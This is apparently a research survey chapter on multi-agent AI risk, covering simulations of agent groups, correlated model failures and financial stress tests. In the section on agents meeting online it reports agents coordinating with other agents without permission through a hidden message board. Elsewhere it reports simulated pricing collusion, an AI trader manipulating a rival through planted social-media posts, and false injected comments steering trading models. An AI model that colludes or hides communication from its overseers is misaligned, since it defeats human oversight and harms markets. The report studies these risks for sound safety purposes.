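*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing agents through a "governance graph", which sets out who may act, what others can observe and which actions carry a penalty. The proposal is theoretical, but a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), applies it to collusion between simulated firms, where researchers can check whether the penalties work. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two sellers that use the same language model, which has a built-in bias in how it sets prices. Researchers could estimate that bias from the model's answers and then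 test whether it predicts prices in a simulated market.

### Running an assessment

A clinic that wants to let patients' agents book appointments must first choose which agents to simulate, but it can't control which ones patients will use. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a framework for agents that work across organisations. Because the clinic can't control the choice, it should test several mixes of models, in groups as large as it expects on a busy morning.

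The clinic then has to decide what each agent is trying to achieve and what its actions cost. An agent that can hold five appointments for free will probably behave differently from one that pays for each cancellation. It also has to choose whether the agents can communicate through direct messages, shared notes or only the public calendar.

It should start by changing one of these at a time. If it doubled the number of agents and added a group chat together, it couldn't tell which had changed the results. Once it knows what each change does, it can test combinations, since some remedies work better together, as the safety lead and the safety specification did.

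Each version needs a comparison with a single agent that has the same model, information and instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested a single agent whose prompt included two extra sentences about safety, to check that their remedies did more than remind the agents to care about safety.

The budget also matters when comparing a group of agents with agents working independently. Anthropic had a group of 45 Mythos Preview agents search for security flaws, and they found 266, while independent agents found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were in code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the cost per flaw was similar.

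The main result should be an outcome for the whole group, such as the share of urgent patients seen in time. The clinic should also check who is worse off. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and agents chose routes after receiving the same traffic warning. In one mixed group, the people's journeys averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80, a difference that an average for the whole group would hide.

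Assessments need repeated runs because the same agents can behave differently each time. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most versions about 30 times and looked at the worst tenth of results as well as the average. Repeated runs can be expensive. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once each with separate Opus 5 agents takes 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

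### How simulations can mislead

A simulated agent often has simpler incentives than a real one. The pricing agents' task was to maximise profit, but a real company must also consider competition law and its reputation. Keppo and colleagues found that agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, so an experiment without such instructions may exaggerate the risk from a company that would include them, though it may be realistic for a company that wouldn't.

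Tests on small groups can overstate or understate a problem. A test with two or three sellers would suggest that collusion is a serious problem, while one with five would suggest that it is not. With the shared computing budget, a test with four agents would have missed most of the inactivity that appeared with sixteen.

Simulated agents may also be too alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents with different users and histories would probably vary more. Such similarity can affect how well a group performs. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide themselves between two services, and they left less capacity unused when each received a different random number than when all nine received the same one.

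Finally, a result may depend heavily on the prompt. The clinic agents did worse than a coordinator until they were given three instructions, after which they did better, with no change to the model. Researchers should repeat an experiment with several reasonable prompts before drawing conclusions about a model or a type of team. Hammond and colleagues also call for studies of how well simulations match real deployments, which would test all of these assumptions together.

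### Agents meeting online

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and seemed to offer a way to observe agents outside the laboratory. According to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), more than 1.5 million agents registered within weeks.

*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 AI agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of their communities and enforced them on others, but had little real dialogue. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) similarly found a network whose overall shape resembled that of human social networks, but without sustained exchanges. Governance, religion and mutual aid seemed to appear within days, which *Agents in the Wild* (2026) calls an "illusion of sociality".

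It is also unclear how much of this the agents did by themselves, because people could tell their agents what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the timing of posts to try to distinguish autonomous agents from those directed by people. Agents left to themselves become active on a regular schedule, so the gaps between their posts should be similar. The researchers divided the standard deviation of these gaps by their average, and took a result below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1 as a sign of human involvement. This is only a rough test, since an agent could also post on schedule what a person had told it to.

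Some security tests in 2026 provide firmer evidence. Anderson describes cases in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic coordinated with other agents without permission, in OpenAI's case through a hidden message board. However, OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse. The cases show that agents can start to coordinate without being asked, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

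A clinic that opened its calendar to agents could collect more useful evidence. If it could identify each agent, it could record what each one requested, which patients were seen in time and which lost their appointments, and compare these records with its simulation's predictions.

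## Measuring shared weaknesses and correlated failure

Many of the agents that patients sent to such a clinic would probably run on the same few models. If one of those models misread the clinic's cancellation rules, every agent built on it could make the same mistake on the same morning. This would be a *correlated failure*, in which components fail together more often than they would if they failed independently. Correlated failure matters most to people relying on a backup, because a second AI system gives little protection if it fails whenever the first one does.

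### Why organisations choose the same model

*Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

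A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one of many applicants is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. Each firm's recruiter ranks her first half the time, independently of the other recruiter, and the algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time. Any list that doesn't rank her first ranks her too low to be hired. The table gives each firm's chance of hiring her.

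| | Firm 2 uses its recruiter | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses its recruiter | Firm 1 37.5%, Firm 2 37.5% | Firm 1 32.5%, Firm 2 52.5% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm | Firm 1 52.5%, Firm 2 32.5% | Firm 1 35%, Firm 2 35% |

If each firm uses its own recruiter, the firms miss her only when both recruiters do, so one of them hires her 75% of the time. If both use the algorithm, they miss her in the same cases, and the figure falls to 70%. But each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it and end up slightly worse off than if it did not exist.

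With these recruiters, this happens only if the algorithm is right between about 67% and 75% of the time. If it is less accurate, a firm whose rival uses it should keep its recruiter, and if it is more accurate, both firms gain. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how the rankings err, such a range exists no matter how good the recruiters are. They did not show that real algorithms fall within it.

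Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the firms' free choices produce at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, provided each list is more likely to be right than wrong about the order of any two candidates. In the example, the best arrangement is for only one firm to use the algorithm, which gives an 85% chance that some firm hires the outstanding applicant. The guarantee weakens if the lists are systematically biased.

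When hiring models share errors, applicants can lose more than firms do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated a job market with real CVs in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of its list. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this overlap in rejections is reasonable, since firms that want the same skills should reject some of the same people. The harm falls on good applicants whom all the models underrate. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who get several offers can choose between them.

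Shared training data can cause the same problem as a shared model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers a small group of qualified people who happen to be missing from a dataset. Every model trained on that data may reject them, and training more models on it would not help. If one person in 1,000 belongs to the group, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including none of them. With 5,000 records, the chance is below 1%.

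### How many opinions ten agents are worth

Averaging several judgements helps because errors in different directions cancel out. Suppose *n* judges are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the judges' average is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times the variance of a single judge. For independent judges it would be 1/n. The effective number of independent judges is therefore

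n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found an average correlation of 0.679 between copies of the same model, across four small open-weight models. Ten agents with this correlation are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4, independent agents. Even a million would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5, because the result cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

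The researchers also had ten copies of one model bet on the answers to quiz questions in a simulated prediction market. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Forty copies did no better. The correlation between different models was about 0.4, which would make ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. These figures may be unusually high, because the questions came from a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. In one family of models, the training stage that teaches a model to prefer the answers people like raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

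Panels of AI judges have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges of shopping data were worth about 2.6 votes, but the panel did better than any single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. The number of effective votes is therefore not enough to decide whether to use a panel, since that also depends on how much better the best member is than the rest.

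### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a hospital has three safeguards between a wrong dose and the patient, and each misses 1% of errors. If they fail independently, all three miss the same error with probability 0.01³, or once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as an ambiguous entry in the patient's record. The chance that all three fail is then

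0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

or about once in a thousand. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. The shared cause accounts for almost all of the risk, so a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would add almost nothing. Reducing the shared part from a tenth of failures to a hundredth would cut the risk to about one in 10,000. Anyone who multiplies failure rates to argue that a deployment is safe therefore needs evidence about shared causes.

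Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for two checkers. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 10% and 5%, this is 0.5% if the errors are independent and about 2.5% if ρ is 0.3.

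The formula helps explain why Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from pairing models from different families. They paired 15 open-weight models and used the models' internal activity to judge whether they accepted each claim. Pairing across families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activity, the share was slightly higher for mixed-family pairs. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a buyer would do better to test particular pairs than to rely on the models having different makers.

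For three or more models, even the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the models fail together. For example, three models might answer four questions. In one case, all three fail on the first question, and each fails alone on one of the others. In another, none fails on the first question, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both cases, each model fails twice and any two fail together once, but all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

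Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote or other way of choosing among the models' answers could have got those problems right. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure.

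### Evidence from quizzes, forecasts and programs

Kim and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how often models make the same mistake. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but models from different companies also agreed far more often than chance would predict.

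Forecasts of real events seem to give an even stronger result, but the measure used can show correlated errors when nobody has made a mistake. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors, measured as the forecast minus the outcome, had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But three people who each gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure. A clearer sign of shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

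Spiro also checked whether people on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT's launch, and detected no effect. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size estimated.

Software engineers have studied this problem for much longer. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, kept the 48 programs that passed an initial test, and ran each on a million random inputs.

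Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometry error. For the smallest circle containing three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Changing the programming language or the agent did not reliably prevent this.

Having three programs vote still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two sound programs can easily outvote one bad one. The share that never failed rose less, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. Voting did little when two of the three programs had the same geometry mistake.

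Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used more varied tasks, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Single programs that had passed a basic check were fully correct 88% of the time, and voting among five programs gave correct results 91% of the time. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

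### Whether better models err more alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even after accounting for shared developers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming, where the strongest models' failures overlapped least with those of other models.

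The type of task may explain the difference. In a multiple-choice test, the questions that good models still get wrong may be the ones with a single tempting wrong answer. In programming, weak models share simple faults that strong models avoid. On one problem, for example, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow, and the strongest models wrote none. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, so the pattern may not hold for them.

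Even if better models' errors are more correlated, the models may fail together less often. Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula for two checkers, both are wrong 8.8% of the time. If two better models are each wrong 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong only 3.1% of the time. But the second model catches only 38% of the first one's errors in the better pair, compared with 56% in the original pair. Upgrading both models would therefore improve the system but make the second model a less useful check, which could be dangerous if the organisation also stopped having people review the results.

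### One outage, two rival chatbots

AI systems can also fail together when nothing is wrong with their models. On 18 November 2025, many people could not reach either OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Both websites relied on Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for much of the web.

According to Cloudflare, its engineers had changed the permissions on a database, which doubled the size of a file used to detect automated visitors. The file exceeded a limit in the company's software, causing the software to crash across its network. Most traffic was flowing normally again after about three hours. A hospital that used one chatbot's website as a backup for the other could have lost both, and it could not have discovered this risk by comparing the models' answers.

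### Auditing dependence

A dependency audit starts with a list of every important task that uses AI and what each one relies on. Here is part of such a list for an imaginary hospital:

| Task | Supplier | Underlying model | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting discharge letters | Company A | Model X | Cloud 1 |
| Checking doses in the letters | Company B | Model X | Cloud 2 |
| Answering patients' messages | Company C | Model Y | Cloud 1 |

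The hospital has three suppliers, but the program that checks the doses uses the same model as the program that writes them. Losing Cloud 1 would stop both the letters and the replies to patients. The full list should also include services such as Cloudflare, the login system, and any data or search tools that the programs share.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists six things that two AI systems can have in common:

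- training data
- the base model from which developers made them
- the vendor and its training methods
- tools and prompts
- the method of checking
- what the check compares the work against

Switching vendors may change only some of these. The last is easy to overlook. If the letter and the dose check both rely on a patient record with the wrong weight, two unrelated models can both approve the wrong dose.

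Suppliers may not say which model they use, but test results can give a clue. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no published connection between the two. Agreement this close is a good reason to ask suppliers whether their models share an origin, though it does not prove that they do.

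The hospital should then give the same cases to all the systems that are supposed to protect one another, and count how often they all fail on the same case. When one system checks another's work, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the other system's errors that the checker misses by the share of independently planted errors that it misses. If the dose checker misses 10% of planted errors but 30% of those made by the letter-writing program, the ratio is 3, meaning it misses the program's errors three times as often as a test with planted errors would suggest.

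Rare joint failures take many cases to find. Even after 3,000 cases without one, the hospital could be only about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. It may also not know the right answers for that many cases. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this second problem by asking each model about two statements that cannot both be true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error, and nobody has to know which statement is true. The method can't detect cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

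Finally, the hospital should simulate losing a provider. It could switch off Cloud 1's services for an afternoon, with staff ready to restore them, and record how long it takes to send letters another way. It should not assume that the backup will have spare capacity, because the failed provider's other customers may turn to the same backup. How such a failure spreads between institutions should be studied in a test of the whole sector. A provider can also keep running but give wrong answers, so the hospital should put plausible errors into a test copy of the system and see whether anyone notices.

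### When variety is worth its cost

The best argument for sharing a model is that it may be much better than the alternatives. If three models are each right 80% of the time and fail independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time, which is still worse than one model that is right 95% of the time. Of the programs from Nogueira and colleagues' best model that passed the basic check, 98% were fully correct, and no combination of two models beat it. Users of a shared model can also split the cost of testing, and a correction reaches all of them at once. A faulty update can reach them just as quickly, as Cloudflare's did.

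Combining models is more promising when they are about equally good and fail on different cases. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to identify such models from their writing alone. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much each pair of models' answers shrank when compressed together. Answers with less structure in common shrink less. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups, which is a modest gain given that it requires running five models.

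A second model can be useful even if a vote would not improve accuracy. The hospital could send a letter to a doctor whenever two models disagree about the dose, without knowing which is right. The main drawback is the time doctors would spend on false alarms. A simple program that rejects any dose above a fixed limit may be an even better option because it doesn't share a language model's blind spots, though it would not catch a normal dose of the wrong drug.

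Protecting against outages is a separate problem from avoiding shared mistakes. A backup provider's model can keep the letters going out during an outage even if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the main one, as long as it does not depend on the same cloud or network.

An organisation that switches to a different system can make others better off and itself worse off. In the hiring example, if one of two firms using the algorithm went back to its own recruiter, the chance that somebody hired the outstanding applicant would rise from 70% to 85%. But that firm's own chance would fall from 35% to 32.5%, so it has no reason to switch unless someone pays it to. A health service that buys AI for many hospitals does have a reason to give them different models, because it gets the combined benefit.

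## Stress-testing a sector: finance as the main example

A health service that gives its hospitals different models still needs to know what would happen if one of those models failed. The affected hospitals might send patients to others, which might then run out of beds. This would be a *cascade*, a failure that spreads from one part of a system to others that depend on it. A single hospital can't predict a cascade because it doesn't know how full the others are or what they would do.

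Finance has the most developed methods for studying cascades. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have regularly run *stress tests*, in which they describe a severe but plausible shock, such as a deep recession, and work out which banks could survive it. They are starting to adapt these tests to AI.

### How a local failure spreads

Institutions that own the same bonds or use the same AI supplier share an exposure, so one event can hurt all of them at once. Feedback between automated decisions can then make the event worse. An agent sells because a price is falling, its sale pushes the price lower, and the lower price makes other agents sell, even though each may be following its instructions. If this happens within seconds, nobody has time to understand it and stop it.

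Automated trading caused this kind of feedback long before language models. On 6 May 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to American share prices. US regulators later found that the program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. When fast-trading firms began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster. According to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So et al., 2026), this "flash crash" briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Most prices recovered within about half an hour.

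A run on a bank may be harder to reverse. Banks lend out most of the money that customers deposit, so even a sound bank can fail if too many customers want their money back at once. *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond. According to Banking Exchange, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference that human approval was "unlikely to be realistic" for everything agents do, so the obvious remedy of having a person approve each transfer may not be practical.

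### What central banks have said

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) discusses two AI risks that are easy to confuse. One comes from the money that companies borrow to build data centres. If a borrower can't repay, its lenders lose money whether or not they use AI. The other comes from using AI, and it could hurt a bank that has never lent to a technology company. Both could happen at once if an AI supplier went bankrupt and cut off its customers, but they need different tests. A test of AI use starts with a model or supplier failing rather than a borrower defaulting.

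In trading, the main fear is that many agents will react alike. Barr raised this concern about traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data. In *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that trading agents might collude or threaten market liquidity.

Problems in lending would probably develop more slowly. The same committee warned in April 2025 that if many lenders used models with a common weakness, they could all misjudge the same risks and so misprice loans. The mistake might become visible only when borrowers stopped paying.

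The operational concern is that banks share technology and suppliers, and that attackers also have AI. According to UK Finance (2026), a trade association, the Bank's July report suggested that frontier AI could leave firms less time to fix security flaws. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) admitted that advances in finding such flaws had surprised central bankers that spring.

Most financial firms have not yet given agents much freedom. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46% let agents act within set limits. Only 2% gave any agent broad autonomy. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports these figures and says the committee considers agents' use in the most important financial functions limited. Human traders interviewed for St. Clair's *Agentic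 traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) said much the same, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators across major economies, has concentrated on what each firm should do. The FSB (2026) proposed 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, covering governance and each stage of development and use. *Promoting global financial stability through strong financial sector policies* says the FSB has since finalised them. The practices should reduce the number of local failures, but every firm could follow all 12 and still own the same bonds as its rivals and use agents that sell them at the same moment.

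British MPs therefore recommended stress tests specifically for AI. According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, Breeden replied that the Bank was already running tests to understand AI's risks. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include frontier AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience. That test concerns cyberattacks and interrupted services, so it probably won't show how trading agents would behave in a falling market.

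### A cascade with four institutions

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two banks, a fund and an insurer each own £100 million of the same bonds.

The analyst first defines the shock. A false news report says that the company that issued the bonds is in trouble. AI systems elsewhere in the market treat the report as true and sell, and the price falls from 100 to 95.

Next, the analyst maps how the institutions depend on one another. In this example, the only link is that all four own the same bonds. A real map would also include loans between the institutions, the suppliers they share and the services they sell to one another.

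The analyst then sets a rule for how each institution reacts. In this case, each has an agent that sells all its bonds as soon as the loss exceeds a fixed buffer. Every sale pushes the price down by 4 more, and the seller gets the new, lower price. Running the cascade gives this result:

| Institution | Buffer | What its agent does | Price afterwards | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | £4m | Sells after losing £5m | 91 | £9m |
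| Bank B | £7m | Sells after losing £9m | 87 | £13m |
| Fund C | £12m | Sells after losing £13m | 83 | £17m |
| Insurer D | £20m | Holds | 83 | £17m |

The total loss is £56 million, compared with £20 million if nobody had sold. Insurer D did nothing and still lost £17 million, more than three times what the false report alone would have cost it.

Finally, the analyst looks for the intervention that reduces the loss most. Suppose a regulator can add £3 million to one buffer:

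| Where the extra £3m goes | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Bank A | £20m |
| Bank B | £36m |
| Fund C | £48m |
| Insurer D | £56m |

Bank A seems to be the clear choice for the extra money, but only for this shock. If the report had pushed the price down by 7.5 instead of 5, both banks would have sold at once and the total loss would have been £70 million, whether or not Bank A had the extra money. An analyst who tested only the first shock would have recommended a remedy that fails when the shock is slightly larger.

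The result also depends on how far each sale moves the price, which is hard to know in advance because buyers tend to withdraw in a crisis. If each sale moved the price by 1 instead of 4, only Bank A would sell, and the total loss would be £24 million.

Giving Bank A a different AI model would not help if its agent still had to sell at the same loss. Delaying the sale by an hour might help, because someone at Bank A could discover that the report was false and the price could recover in that time.

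### Simulating a market of AI investors

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) took similar steps for a much larger imaginary market, in which agents manage many clients' savings. Each agent forms a view of 20 shares, decides how much of each to hold, checks the risk and trades. Some agents automatically reduce a client's holdings when prices become volatile, and some halve them after a loss of more than 15%. Clients also consult their agents more often after a big market move, which bunches the trading together. Kohli based the share prices on real returns from 1990 to 2022 and added the effect of the agents' own trades.

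In the worst 1% of cases, the agents pushed the market down 1.47 to 1.90 times as far over five days as older automated advisers did. The older advisers had the same views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents that managed 10% of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points.

Kohli then compared interventions and found that, as with Bank A, the rule for selling mattered more than the model. Spreading clients across more AI providers changed the loss by only 0.2%. Varying the agents' risk settings, spreading their trades over several days, and adding a circuit breaker together cut the loss by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients.

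But this simulation didn't use a language model. Kohli represented the agents' views with equations that allowed only small departures from each client's long-term plan, so a change of view mostly moved money from one stock to another. The finding that the number of providers hardly matters depends on this assumption. If a widely used model advised all its clients to sell everything, its market share would matter a lot. Kohli did find that a single compromised provider would do about 5.7 times as much damage at today's level of concentration as in a diversified market.

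Ross and colleagues gave real language models bad information. Their market had one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90 over 100 rounds. Some traders were copies of one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash), and the rest bought and sold at random. The models received an estimate of the true value, and the more of them there were, the more closely the price followed it.

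The researchers then added eight comments to every model's instructions in every round, each claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In a market with only language models, the price was now five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. Every order had moved the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but only 42% of Sonnet's did when the comments were false.

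This shows how a shared source of information can make a stabilising group of traders harmful, but the size of the effect is probably exaggerated. The comments contained both false information and instructions to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured how well the models followed instructions. Every trader read the same false comments, and no other source contradicted them. Each condition had only three runs. The market also had no other assets and no participants who could adapt their strategies or withdraw when trading became risky.

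False comments on that scale might come from another trader. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a simulation in which an AI trader controlled a language model that posted on social media. The trader learned to manipulate a rival that traded on public sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

#### When different models share a market

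One might hope that a mixture of models would be calmer than copies of one. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested this with a classic laboratory experiment. In each of 50 rounds, six agents forecast the price of an asset that pays an average dividend of 3, when cash earns 5% interest. The price is

(average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The asset is worth 60, and if everyone forecasts 60, the price is exactly 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.1, so a shared mistaken forecast nearly comes true. When people played the game, five of six groups produced a bubble, which Saxena and colleagues define as a price above 300 for at least three rounds.

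Five of the 15 models formed bubbles when they played with copies of themselves. The researchers then put six different models together, only two of which had formed bubbles when playing with their own copies. A bubble appeared in about half of the 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm period.

When Gemini 3 Flash played only with copies of itself, it always forecast exactly 60. When it played with five copies of Qwen3-14B, which does form bubbles, it soon began to follow the trend. It earned more than the other agents and made the market more volatile. A regulator who tested Gemini 3 Flash only with its own copies would have concluded that it steadies the market.

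These agents only made forecasts. They could not borrow, run out of money or react to news, so the experiment is better evidence of how expectations spread than of how often real markets would crash.

#### Whether simulated traders resemble real ones

Not all the evidence points towards more instability. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models copied one another less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) ran year-long simulations with American shares and found that the models' changes in trading style only partly matched theories of investor behaviour. Language models could therefore misrepresent human investors in a simulation, even if they represent AI traders well.

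Records from live markets would help to settle this, but the survey found no study that had recorded how agents at different firms coordinate in a real market. Meanwhile, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a better simulation. It will compare language models that manage investments with managers that follow fixed rules, and will also examine, among other things, behaviour under stress and possible interventions (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The project does not appear to have published results yet.

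A simulation can only include reactions that somebody has thought of or that the models produce. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that people may be unable to anticipate how advanced agents will act, even as the agents learn to predict people. Brunnermeier proposes separating markets so that some remain as a human fallback. This would limit the damage from a cascade that no stress test had predicted, but the drawback is that each part of a divided market has fewer buyers and sellers.

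### Energy and health

The same steps work in other sectors, but the buffers and losses are different. In a power grid, the buffer is the spare capacity of lines and generators. One reaction rule is that automatic switches disconnect an overloaded line. Its power then flows through the remaining lines and may overload them too.

In the North American blackout of August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio power company stopped working, and for more than an hour the operators didn't know. During that time, power lines sagged into trees and shut down one after another. The final cascade took only minutes, and about 50 million people lost power. Operators couldn't pause the grid to give themselves time to think, as a stock exchange can pause trading, because a grid has to match supply to demand continuously.

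AI could add new ways for electricity demand to move all at once. Suppose AI agents charge 100,000 electric cars when power is cheap, and every agent chooses midnight. At 7 kilowatts each, the cars would add 700 megawatts almost at once, roughly the output of a large generator. Britain already requires new home chargers to wait for a random period, normally up to ten minutes, before they respond to a change in price or schedule. This resembles Kohli's remedy of spreading out trades, and it works whichever model the agents use.

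In health, the buffers are beds, staff and time, and a death, unlike a financial loss, cannot be made good by a later payment. Dependencies are also harder to map. Banks report their loans and investments to regulators in standard forms, but there is rarely an equivalent record of which AI systems each hospital uses or where it would send its patients if those systems failed. In *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, the AI Safety Institute also raised the possibility that AI used by emergency services could fail in a coordinated way during a crisis, when spare capacity would be lowest.

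Some cascades in health would be financial. Ross and colleagues describe hospitals whose AI writes bills to get the highest payment, and insurers whose AI looks for reasons to refuse those bills. Each side learns from the other, so bills and refusals could both increase even though the care stays the same. Ross and colleagues have not simulated this. A simulation would need data from both hospitals and insurers, who have little reason to share it.

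The energy and health sectors both plan for emergencies. Grid operators constantly check that the network could survive the loss of any one major component, and North American utilities hold a large security exercise every two years. But nobody appears to regularly test how an AI failure would spread through a whole energy or health system.

### Tabletop exercises

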